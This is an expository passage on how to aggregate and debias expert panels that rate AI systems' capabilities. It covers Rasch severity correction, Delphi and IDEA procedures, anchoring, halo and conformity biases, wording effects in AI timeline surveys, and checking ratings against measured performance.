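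The formula follows from dividing the variation in ratings between two sources. If r is 0.30, then 3 parts in 10 come from differences between the things rated and 7 come from the individual expert. Averaging the ratings of 11 experts shrinks the 7 parts to 7/11, or 0.64, and leaves the 3 parts unchanged. The reliability is therefore 3/3.64, or about 0.83. Adding ten more experts raises it only to 0.90.

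Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that all the experts share, and the formula counts that mistake as reliability. Suppose one of the 3 shared parts comes from a common mistake, such as overrating AI on every item that resembles a famous benchmark. The formula still gives 0.83 for 11 experts, because they all make the same mistake. But only 2/3.64, or 55%, of the variation in their average reflects what the system can do. Adding more experts could not raise that share above 67%.

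Adding more experts also doesn't help if they are answering different questions. In numeracy, a larger panel would have given a more stable average, but that average would mainly have reflected the share of experts who had imagined narrow systems.

### The small and large panels in the PISA study

In 2022 the OECD tested whether a larger panel would give different results. Twelve of its core experts and 33 new recruits rated AI on publicly released PISA science questions. The results below show each group's average confidence that AI could answer the questions.

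| Difficulty of the questions | 12 core experts | 33 new experts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (Levels 1 and 2) | 78% | 73% |
| Medium (Levels 3 and 4) | 62% | 53% |
| Hard (Levels 5 and 6) | 56% | 45% |

The OECD concluded that the two approaches gave similar results and that using more experts did not add value. It decided to rely on small groups of familiar experts in future, which was reasonable given how hard the larger group had been to recruit. If the reliability of one expert's ratings was about 0.30, increasing the panel from 12 to 33 would have raised the reliability of the average only from 0.84 to 0.93.

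The evidence that the groups agreed is weaker. The new experts were less confident at every level, and on hard questions the gap was 11 points. In the OECD's literacy and science studies, experts' average ratings had a standard deviation of around 16 points. With that spread, chance would typically produce a gap of about 5 points between groups of 12 and 33, about half the gap on hard questions. However, experts' ratings may vary more on a few hard questions than their overall averages do, which would make the 11-point gap less surprising.

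The groups differed in composition and procedure as well as size. Nearly half of the new experts were graduate students. The new experts used a continuous scale from 0% to 100% and had no contact with one another, while the core experts received the questions in advance and later met to discuss the results. These differences could have widened the gap between the groups or hidden a larger one.

An 11-point gap is small enough to ignore in a rough picture of what AI could do in 2022, but too large to ignore when measuring progress. If the OECD had used the core group one year and the new group the next, AI would have seemed to get much worse at hard science questions. Either group can work if the organiser uses the same kind of panel each time or has both panels rate a reference system.

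### Correcting for severity with a Rasch model

If every expert rates every system, a strict expert lowers all the averages equally and does no harm to the ranking. Often nobody has time for that, and a system can then come out badly because it happened to get the strict experts. A many-facet Rasch model estimates each expert's severity and removes it. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) credits the model to Linacre's work of 1989 and calls it one of the most widely used for ratings by human judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and language models that scored text summaries. Adapted to experts who rate AI systems on test items, the equation is:

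log (probability of rating c + 1 / probability of rating c) = system's level − expert's severity − item's difficulty − threshold for moving from c to c + 1

All four terms are measured on one scale in logits, which are logarithms of odds. A higher level makes a high rating more likely, while a stricter expert or a harder item makes it less likely. The threshold is included because moving from a 4 to a 5 may be harder than moving from a 2 to a 3.

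Suppose two experts judge one system on 40 equally difficult items. Anna says Yes to 30 of them, which is odds of 3 to 1, and Ben says Yes to 20, which is odds of 1 to 1. Ben's odds are a third of Anna's, so he is stricter by log 3, or 1.1 logits. Later, only Ben judges a new system, and he says Yes to 30 items. The model estimates Anna's odds by multiplying his by three, which gives 9 to 1, or 36 items out of 40. Adding the earlier ten-item difference instead would give 40 out of 40, which is implausible.

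The correction works only if the experts' ratings overlap. If Anna had rated one system and Ben another, with different items, nobody could tell whether Ben was strict or his system was weak. The OECD's adult skills panel had a related problem because it rated a single imagined system. A Rasch model could compare the panelists' severity, but couldn't show whether the system was weak or the whole panel was strict.

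The model also assumes that a strict expert is always equally strict. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* questions this, because raters may treat some subjects more harshly than others and their severity may change as they work through a series. Vasile Rus interpreted the numeracy task differently in 2016 and 2021, so the assumption would fail if an analyst gave him one severity value for both years.

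Another limit of the basic model is that it assumes every judge is competent, as *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out. Someone who says Yes to half the items at random gets about the same severity estimate as someone who says Yes to the right half. Some extended models therefore add a term for how well each rater tells good work from bad, but estimating it takes more data.

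The basic model, applied to the numeracy ratings, would label the pessimists severe and the optimists lenient. This would be misleading, because many of them had rated different things. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the model to the evaluation of AI, recommends treating a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the quality being measured, rather than adjusting the model until the problem disappears. For example, if one group of experts rates AI low on every item with a table and another doesn't, the organiser should ask both groups what system they had in mind.

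### Mean, median and majority

The mean uses every rating in full, and its squared error can't be larger than the experts' average squared error. If the correct rating is 50 and three experts say 30, 60 and 75, their squared errors average 375. The mean is 55, with a squared error of 25, because errors in different directions partly cancel. If all three experts had overrated the system by 20 points, the mean would be no more accurate than any one of their ratings.

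A single odd answer affects the median less than the mean. If four experts rate a system 70, 75, 75 and 80 and a fifth rates it 10, the mean is 62 and the median is 75. The median is a good choice if the fifth expert misread the question, but a bad one if only that expert had used the system.

When experts split into two camps, the median becomes unstable. Ratings of 10, 10, 10, 90 and 90 have a median of 10. If one expert changes a rating from 10 to 90, the median jumps to 90. The mean moves only from 42 to 58, but neither value is close to any expert's rating. A majority vote is unstable in the same way as the median, as the numeracy results showed.

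### Delphi, IDEA, Cooke and Sheffield

Organisers also have to decide how much the experts should talk to one another. Baret and colleagues distinguish mathematical methods, in which a formula combines separate answers, from behavioural ones, in which the experts work towards a shared answer. Several established procedures mix the two.

| Method | What the experts do | How the organiser gets one result |
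|---|---|---|
| Cooke's classical method | Answer test questions with known answers, then rate alone | Gives more weight to those who did well on the test questions |
| Delphi | Rate alone, see an anonymous summary, then revise, sometimes more than once | Averages the final ratings with equal weights |
| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Rate alone, discuss, then rate alone again | Averages the second ratings, with or without performance weights |
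| Sheffield method | Discuss the question with a trained facilitator | Records the answer that the group agrees on |

In a standard Delphi survey, answers are anonymous, so a famous professor has no more influence than anyone else. But an expert who sees only that the group average is 70% doesn't learn why, and may move towards it just to fit in. IDEA lets experts exchange reasons, mainly to make sure everyone understands the question the same way. Each expert then gives a second rating in private, so their ratings can still differ.

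Murray and colleagues used IDEA to estimate how much AI would help cyber attackers. For each quantity, experts gave their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. A translator could use the same format to estimate how many of 100 contract clauses a system would translate correctly. Experienced forecasters questioned the experts' reasons during the discussion. The experts made both rounds of estimates in their own time because a model could have dozens of quantities, each needing estimates for about five levels of AI capability.

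The Sheffield method depends most on the facilitator, who has to draw in quiet members, cover every issue and withhold their own opinion. When the facilitator does this well, members who know less about a question defer to those who know more, which no equal-weight formula can achieve. They defer to whoever is most confident if the facilitation is poor.

According to Baret and colleagues, discussion suits small, mixed groups and complex questions, while formulas suit large groups and long lists of questions. Rating AI on a human test involves a mixed group and complex questions but also a long list, so the OECD combined a survey with a meeting. However, it did not collect revised ratings, so it missed the benefit of IDEA's second round. An organiser could ask for new ratings on only the ten items with the widest disagreement, which would take minutes instead of hours.

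### Which method is more accurate

There is reasonable evidence that structured revision helps. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other group methods. Delphi was more accurate than averaging people's separate answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not hold for specialists. They are similar to the finding about combining interviewers' ratings of job applicants.

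Researchers disagree more about performance weights. In Cooke's method, experts give ranges for quantities that the organiser already knows. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true values about as often as they should. Those who do badly may get no weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. They set the performance weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and then checked the combined ranges on the rest. On a score that multiplies accuracy by narrowness, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The equally weighted ranges were statistically more accurate, but the performance-weighted ranges usually scored higher because they were much narrower.

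That advantage is more valuable to someone planning for a volcanic eruption, who can't use a range that includes almost everything, than to an organiser who only wants an average rating of an AI system. Bolger and Rowe (2015), who also helped write the OECD's chapter on methods, are sceptical about performance weights. In *There is data, and then there is data*, they argue that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful. Experts who do well on the test questions may not do equally well on the real ones, and the studies that Cooke's supporters reanalyse usually have no known answers to the real questions.

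For AI, the organiser can often find the answers later by running the system, so weighting experts by their accuracy could be tested. The main difficulty is having enough test questions. Suppose one expert is right 70% of the time about whether a system can do a task, and another is right 60% of the time. On 20 test tasks, the weaker expert would do at least as well as the stronger one about three times in ten, so weights based on so few tasks would partly reflect luck. Equal weights are therefore safer for most panels, and the organiser can still use test questions to find experts who have misunderstood the task.

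### When to publish the disagreement

In several of the OECD's studies, the experts agreed in discussion even though their ratings differed. Baret and colleagues report that they could usually reach a broad consensus once they added the experts' comments to the ratings, but never from the ratings alone. They explain that the experts had understood the task differently, and that each knew only some of the latest test results until the others shared theirs. For example, the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reports that all four mathematics specialists thought AI could not yet solve the numeracy test but soon would, although their ratings differed widely.

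The spoken agreement was arguably less informative than the numerical ratings. Two experts can agree that "AI still struggles with charts" even if one expects it to fail on 20% of them and the other on 80%. People may also stay silent in a meeting to be polite. Giving a number at least requires each expert to commit to a specific judgment.

The specialists' discussion seems to have revealed real agreement, because it showed why their numbers differed. To check for real agreement in other cases, the organiser can write down the sentences that the group seems to accept and have each member privately mark them true or false. Murray and colleagues tried a more demanding check on a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing their estimates. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. They tested only one reviewer, but the check can help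 find out whether people who approve a group's conclusions have examined them.

Whether to average the ratings depends on why they differ. If they are scattered around one value and the experts describe the same system, an average is appropriate. If the experts have rated different things, the organiser should ask them to rate each one separately. For the numeracy test, perhaps most of the panel would then have rated narrow systems near 90% and a general one near 10%, and together those two ratings would have been more useful than the published 66%.

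If the experts have the same system in mind and know the same evidence but still fall into camps, the field itself is divided. Baret and colleagues accept that a panel may need two or three estimates if there are distinct schools of thought. The organiser should report how many experts are in each camp, what each camp expects and what result would change their minds. In its summary for numeracy, the OECD instead reports that AI could outperform 57–88% of adults. That range seems to come from comparing AI with adults at two skill levels, so it doesn't show readers that the panel had split into two camps.

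Averaging too early can even produce a result that every expert rejects. Suppose a system must complete two steps to finish a task. One expert gives it a 90% chance on the first step and 10% on the second, and another gives it 10% and 90%. Both therefore put its chance of finishing at 9%. If the organiser averages the estimates for each step before multiplying, both steps become 50%, and the chance of finishing rises to 25%. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the estimates in each run of their simulation from a single expert, chosen at random. This keeps each expert's view intact, so if the experts split into two camps, the combined result shows two separate peaks.

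## Biases in the ratings and how to reduce them

Averaging the ratings doesn't remove a bias that most of the panel shares. Such biases can come from how the organiser runs the interview, what the experts know or what they stand to gain. Psychologists have measured most of these biases, but usually in people judging other people, prices or facts. A panel rating AI may therefore show more or less bias than the figures below suggest.

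### Anchoring

People's estimates move towards a number they have just heard, an effect called anchoring (unrelated to the anchors on a rating scale). An interviewer can cause it by mentioning that the last panel gave a system 70. The first system discussed can have a similar effect, because an expert may rate the next one by adjusting from it, and people tend to adjust too little.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asking them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Expertise gives little protection against this effect. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents value a house after visiting it and reading a folder about it, with a higher asking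 price in some folders than in others. The gap between the agents' valuations was 41% as large as the gap between the asking prices, compared with 48% for students. If a panel reacted as the agents did, mentioning 60 to half of its members and 80 to the other half would move their ratings about 8 points apart.

That gap would be hard to detect in a small panel's data. If experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 16 points, the averages of two groups of six typically differ by about 9 points by chance. Ratings that cluster around last year's figure are another possible sign, but that figure may also have been right.

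Preventing bias is therefore more useful than detecting it, and the simplest method is to hide other people's ratings until the expert has recorded their own. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), a study of how much of people's work AI agents could carry out, gave human raters and language models the same scoring instructions but didn't show the people the models' scores.

Many experts will already have seen a leaderboard, and its figure may anchor their ratings. To reduce this bias, the interviewer can ask why the figure might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this approach on car experts in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). Suggested prices of 2,800 and 5,000 German marks for the same used car led to valuations about 1,000 marks apart. Asking the experts for arguments against the suggested price reduced the gap to about 350 marks.

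### Halo

A halo effect occurs when one impressive ability of a system raises an expert's ratings of its other abilities. For instance, a translator who admires a system's style may not check closely enough whether it kept the meaning. Language models are especially likely to cause this because they write fluently even when they are wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed each of 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly liked his appearance, mannerisms and accent, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The students didn't realise that their overall impression of him had affected these judgements.

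A halo shows up as one expert's nearly equal ratings on criteria that other experts rate very differently. A system can really be good at everything, so the organiser needs to compare the ratings with other evidence, such as a count of marked errors. If texts with few style errors often have many terminology errors, but an expert's ratings of style and terminology always rise and fall together, a halo is likely.

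The usual way to limit the effect of an expert's general impression of a system is to have experts rate every system on one criterion before they start on the next. However, experts still remember which systems impressed them. Giving different criteria to different experts is safer, if there are enough experts.

Training can make raters more accurate or less. In *Effects of Rater Training* (1980), Bernardin and Pence taught raters to recognise and avoid halo and leniency. The trained raters showed less of both, but their ratings also became less accurate, apparently because they had learned to spread out their scores whether or not the performance varied. Practising on examples with agreed scores works better. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of this method, found that it improved accuracy by an average of half a standard deviation, which would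 make about 69% of trained raters more accurate than the average untrained one. However, raters learn the standard of whoever set the agreed scores, so an organiser with an unusual idea of good translation could train a whole panel to share it.

### Severity and avoiding the ends of the scale

A severe expert gives low ratings throughout, often because their professional standards are demanding. A low average rating combined with much the same ranking as everyone else's indicates severity. Severity isn't always a large problem. For example, it explained very little of the physicians' disagreement in HealthBench. Reference systems and Rasch models can correct for it under the conditions given in the two previous sections.

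Other experts avoid the top and bottom of the scale. In AI they have a sensible reason, since a better system will probably appear next year and they want to leave room for it. But avoiding the extremes understates progress. If an old system deserves 10 and a new one 90, an expert who moves both scores halfway towards 50 rates them 30 and 70, and the measured gain falls from 80 points to 40.

People also take the middle of a scale as a hint about what is normal. In *Response Scales* (1985), Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When "more than 2½ hours" was the highest option, 16% chose it. When the scale started with "up to 2½ hours" and had several higher options, 38% chose one of those. An expert with no clear opinion of a system may likewise pick the middle level, regardless of its description.

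The organiser can look for experts whose ratings vary much less than their colleagues' ratings of the same systems. A practice set that includes one terrible translation and one nearly perfect one gives every expert a reason to use both ends of the scale. The evidence that this helps is indirect and comes mainly from the success of training on scored examples. Requiring experts to place a fixed share of systems at each level would be a mistake, because the average rating could then never rise, however much AI improved.

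### Overconfidence

Experts asked for a range tend to give one that is too narrow, partly because a wide range can look like ignorance. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the correct answer. Only 2% of the answers should have fallen outside, but 34% did. After participants saw how badly they had done, the share fell to 19% on new questions.

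The organiser can detect overconfidence only on questions with known answers. If an expert gives 80% ranges for 20 such questions, about four should miss the true answer. A well-calibrated expert would miss eight or more only about 3% of the time.

Some experimental evidence supports Murray and colleagues' format of a range and a best guess followed by a confidence level. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested it with epidemiologists and ecologists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. Ranges adjusted to 80% confidence contained the correct answer 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than usual in such experiments.

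Written reasons can also help, depending on which reasons the interviewer asks for. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people judged their own accuracy better after writing down why they might be wrong. Writing down reasons in favour of their answers did not help. "Please explain your rating" will mostly produce reasons in favour, so the form should ask for the best argument against the rating. The organiser shouldn't treat the reasons as a full account of how the expert decided, since the students Nisbett and Wilson studied misreported the causes of their own judgements.

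### Conformity in discussion

In a meeting, experts may move towards the view of the majority or the most senior person without learning anything. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Solomon Asch had people compare the lengths of lines after hearing several people working with him give the same wrong answer. People judging alone were wrong less than 1% of the time, but those under group pressure accepted the wrong answer in 37% of cases. When one other person gave the right answer, they made a quarter as many errors.

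Rating AI is harder than comparing lines, and an expert often has good reason to defer to someone who knows more. So when experts disagree less after a meeting, they may have either learned something or conformed. Four experts who raise a rating from 40 to 70 have probably learned something if a colleague showed them a new test result, but probably not if he only said that their low ratings surprised him. The organiser can find out which happened by asking each expert privately what changed their mind. Baret and colleagues also mention group polarisation, in which discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leaned.

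Rating privately before the discussion reduces conformity. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, repeated Asch's task and found that people who first wrote down their own answer conformed far less. But committing to an answer can also make an expert slow to accept good evidence. This may be partly why the OECD experts did not revise their ratings, although the length of the survey is the more likely reason.

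A larger study tried to limit conformity through anonymity. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts rated 24 types of AI risk in three anonymous rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. When asked for their top three concerns, they still gave very different answers, and the most common choice drew only 26.8%. This is consistent with low pressure to conform, but some spread was likely anyway with 24 risks to choose from.

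Completely isolating the experts also has a drawback, because sometimes only one of them knows about a relevant system. Organizers can collect links to evidence from everyone and circulate them, without comments or scores, before the rating starts. This is a safer way to share such knowledge than the OECD's group e-mails.

### Interviewer influence

Interviewers can influence answers by how they word questions, how they react and when they probe. In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. The average estimate was about 41 miles an hour when the question used the word "smashed" and 32 when it used "contacted". Asking "How badly does this system handle contracts?" could similarly lead experts to give lower ratings.

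It is less certain that interviewers transmit their expectations when they keep to a script. In *Three Experiments in Experimenter Bias* (1963), Rosenthal and Fode had student experimenters read identical instructions to people who rated photographs of faces. Experimenters told to expect high ratings got higher ones. But Barber, Calverley and colleagues (1969) failed to reproduce this in *Five Attempts to Replicate the Experimenter Bias Effect*.

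To find out whether interviewers affect the ratings, the organiser has to assign experts to them at random and compare the average ratings. With two interviewers and six experts each, only a gap of about 18 points or more could be distinguished from chance, so preventing this bias is again easier than detecting it. The expert can enter ratings on a screen that the interviewer can't see, and the interviewer shouldn't know what result the sponsor hopes for. If interviewers aren't allowed to explain the question, some misunderstandings will go uncorrected, so the organiser should find these when testing the script.

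### Interest

An expert can gain from a rating through an employer, an investment or a research programme. Employees may want their company's system to look good. A researcher who has argued for years that language models can't reason benefits from low ratings, but conflict-of-interest forms don't normally record this.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on self-serving judgement. In one, participants read the same file about a motorcycle accident and took the side of either the injured person or the person being sued for $100,000. They then predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. The injured side's predictions averaged about $14,500 more than the other side's.

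An expert who rates their employer's system higher than other people do may be biased, but may also know things that outsiders don't. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. Company leaders, who probably had the strongest interest in optimism, had expected only slightly too much. This is one writer's scoring, and it covers forecasts rather than ratings, but it suggests that excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could make a panel less accurate.

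Conflicts of interest can also affect which evidence raters and readers see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that its AI development had become very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could have helped competitors. The researchers may have judged fairly, but outsiders can't check, and critics pointed out that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

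Declaring a conflict of interest doesn't remove its effect and may increase it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid advisers to get other people to overestimate the value of a jar of coins. The advisers suggested about $20 on average when their interest was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. They may have felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, or they may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount their advice. People who knew of the interest did not discount the advice enough.

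The organiser should therefore use the declarations of interest instead of just publishing them. It can keep experts from rating their employer's systems, and publish the average rating with and without experts who have a related interest. Asking experts for arguments against their own side also seems to help. In the accident experiments, 35% of pairs normally failed to reach a settlement, but only 4% failed when each side had first listed the weaknesses of its own case.

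A panel may be biased even if no member has a financial interest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. People often choose a field because they expect it to succeed, so recruiting more researchers wouldn't correct this. Adding practitioners who judge the output would help more.

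### Outdated knowledge

AI researchers follow their own subfield closely and hear about the others late. They may also remember a failure that a newer version has since fixed. This outdated knowledge mainly lowers the ratings of new systems, unlike hindsight bias, which affects ratings of old ones.

Baret and colleagues found that the OECD's experts tended to base their ratings on the benchmark results they knew, and nobody could keep up with the thousands that exist. This makes it plausible that language specialists underrated AI on questions with pictures, as Baret and colleagues suspected, but their chapter reports no test of this.

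A test would compare language and vision specialists on both kinds of question. Suppose they give these average ratings:

| | Questions with text only | Questions with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Language specialists | 70 | 40 |
| Vision specialists | 65 | 60 |

General severity can't explain the difference, because the language specialists rate text more leniently than the vision specialists do. The pattern suggests that the language specialists' knowledge of vision is outdated, but the vision specialists may instead be too enthusiastic about their own field. To find out, the organiser would have to check which systems each group had in mind, or run a system on some of the questions.

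A simpler sign is a link between ratings and experience. The model interview guide includes a question about when experts last used a system, so the organiser can compare ratings from those who used it last month with ratings from those who last tried it a year ago. But people who use a system often may also like it more.

Stating the date of the technology in the question makes it clear which systems count. *The Delegation Divide* told its raters to consider publicly available AI agents as of October 2026 and to assume no physical body or robotics. But a date doesn't tell an expert what those agents can do. The study's two language model raters had the same problem, because a model's training data ends some time before its release and they had no tools for looking anything up. Results also age while researchers prepare them for publication. According to Portfolio, the answers in the latest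 AI Impacts survey were more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026.

### Evidence packs and live demonstrations

The most direct way to correct experts' outdated knowledge is to give them all the same recent evidence. The OECD's meetings, where experts exchanged references, suggest that this works. But Baret and colleagues warn that experts will read only a limited amount before a survey that is already long.

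An evidence pack can also bias the panel. The estate agents in Northcraft and Neale's experiment found their misleading asking price in a similar folder. If a system completes 60 of 100 saved tasks and the organiser picks ten impressive results for the pack, an expert could reasonably conclude that the system almost never fails. Ten results chosen at random would include about four failures. For published tests, the organiser can decide beforehand which results to include, such as all those on five named benchmarks since January, and ask one enthusiast and one sceptic what is missing.

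Even a fair evidence pack makes the experts less independent, because they all share any errors it contains. The organiser can measure the pack's influence by collecting a quick private rating before the experts open it. This takes time and may commit them to an outdated opinion, so it is probably best to ask only half the panel for this early rating.

Live demonstrations are more vivid than documents and can be more misleading. A system that succeeds on 60% of tasks has a 22% chance of completing all three tasks in a short demonstration and a 6% chance of failing all three. More than a quarter of such demonstrations would give a badly wrong impression, even if nobody chose the tasks unfairly. A single brilliant answer may also create a halo effect, leading experts to rate the system's other answers too highly. Experts should try the system on their own tasks to learn how it behaves, then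 rate a larger set of saved outputs.

### How wording changes the answer

The surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and others provide the clearest example of this bias in AI. One version of a question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another asks the same about every occupation. Both concern what is feasible, regardless of adoption. The table shows the years by which respondents collectively gave each outcome a 50% chance. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The last comes from Portfolio's report on the latest edition of the survey, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents.

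| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist largely of tasks, so if machines can do every task, it is hard to see why they would need another 56 years to do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two questions got different answers. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then did the same for an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. That last estimate may have anchored their answer about all occupations. Respondents may also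 have taken "task" to mean something short, such as folding laundry, and "occupation" to mean years of responsibility. The published results can't separate these explanations, but asking some respondents about all occupations without the earlier questions would test the anchoring one.

In 2016, the median answers for full automation were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance, according to Grace and colleagues. Respondents who gave such round numbers probably had only a rough date in mind, which makes it easier for a question's wording to change their answers.

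The two versions of the question can even show change in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks moved one year closer, while the date for occupations moved 28 years further away. Between 2022 and 2024 both moved closer, so that trend doesn't depend on the choice of question.

The form of the answer also affects the estimate. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being met, and the others gave the probability that it would be met by a given year. For all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first form and 34 years away with the second.

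Some changes of wording have little effect. Portfolio reports that in 2024 the average estimated chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 18.3% on the general question and 18.2% when the researchers pooled three versions of it. Organisers can't tell in advance which changes will matter, so they should keep the wording fixed between rounds. *The Delegation Divide* went further and set its scoring program not to start the main run if anyone had changed a single character of the instructions.

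The wording of a question can also change after the experts have answered it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap of about 69 years to a question about machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical human, but Grace's team asked about every task. With the weaker definition, the gap would hardly be surprising, since most professions could well be automated long before the last one.

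The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had a similar problem. Its experts estimated what share of panel members would later say that a scenario of rapid progress best matched the world in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario and then corrected it, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. An expert who thinks rapid progress very unlikely could still answer 23% because they expect some colleagues to choose that scenario.

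One response is to combine the versions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, and suggests reporting a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range shows the uncertainty better than a single year. But it mixes ordinary uncertainty with the unexplained effect of the wording, so readers should see the separate results as well.

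When the panel is small, the interviewer can go back to the experts with follow-up questions. If a translator says that AI can do all of a translator's tasks but not the job, the interviewer should ask what is missing. It might be dealing with clients or taking legal responsibility, which would give the organiser another criterion. Splitting a vague term into its separate meanings in advance also helps. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides responsibility into obligation, capability and causal influence, since someone may be able to prevent a harm without having caused it.

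Asking experts both versions of a question can create a new bias, because they may adjust the second answer to match the first. Randomising the order balances this effect across the panel but does not remove it from any one person's answers. Randomising also conflicts with the fixed order of a structured interview. With a small panel, the best compromise is to use two fixed orders, each with half of the experts, as in the model guide's comparison of old and new translations.

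### Finding a severe rater and a halo

The invented ratings below are for one translation system, on a scale from 0 to 100. One expert rates severely, and another shows signs of the halo effect.

| Expert | Meaning | Terminology | Style | Layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 45 | 30 | 60 | 15 | 37.5 |
| C | 75 | 55 | 80 | 45 | 63.75 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 81.25 |
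| E | 65 | 50 | 75 | 40 | 57.5 |

Expert B is severe, rating every criterion about 18 to 27 points below the average of A, C and E but ranking the four criteria in the same order. Expert D's ratings probably show a halo effect. D roughly agrees with the others about style, the system's best feature, but rates the other three criteria almost as highly. The effect is largest for layout, where D raises the panel's average from 35 to 44. Before excluding D's ratings, the organiser should ask which version D used and show D a page with bad layout, because D may be the only one who has seen the latest update.

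## Checking ratings against measured performance

Researchers can often check experts' ratings of a current AI system by running the system on the task. Baret and colleagues make this point about the OECD's panels. Most methods for questioning experts deal with uncertain quantities or future events, but what computers can do now should be knowable. An organiser can therefore include some survey items that researchers will also test the system on, then compare the ratings with the results item by item.

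### Designing the comparison

If a panel rates a system on 100 translation tasks but the organiser can test it on only 40, the organiser should draw those 40 at random before the survey opens. Choosing the tasks that are easiest to test would reveal little about the other 60, because short tasks with clear answers are probably also the easiest to rate. The experts shouldn't know which tasks are in the sample, or they may take more care over those.

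The organiser then stores the ratings before anyone runs the system. The testers use the version, tools and number of attempts given in the rating instructions, and ideally run each task several times. Ten runs would match the question suggested earlier, in which experts estimate how many of ten attempts would be completely correct.

Some tasks have no answer key. A direct test of a translation system still needs professionals to mark its work, so the organiser is really comparing one kind of judgement with another. This is still useful, since the markers have the finished text in front of them. But they should be different people from the panel and shouldn't see its ratings. An expert who predicted failure may otherwise look harder for mistakes. (Forum AI's check on its automated judges ran the other way, with expert labels as the standard.)

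Comparing only the totals can make a poor panel look perfect. Suppose the experts predict that a system will complete 12 of 20 tasks, and it completes 12. If they predicted only seven of those 12 successes, they were right about those seven tasks and three that the system failed. That is 10 of 20, or 50%, slightly worse than the 52% expected by chance.

Like agreement between experts, the share of correct ratings can be high by chance if the system succeeds on almost everything. It helps to group the tasks by rating, as in this invented example:

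| Panel's average rating | Tasks tested | Successes expected from the rating | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 40 | 22.5 | 29 |

This panel ranked the groups correctly but was too pessimistic about all of them. An organiser who only wants to know how many of the remaining 60 tasks the system could do doesn't need the panel, because the random sample already suggests 72.5%, or about 44 tasks. The ratings are useful for predicting which tasks those are.

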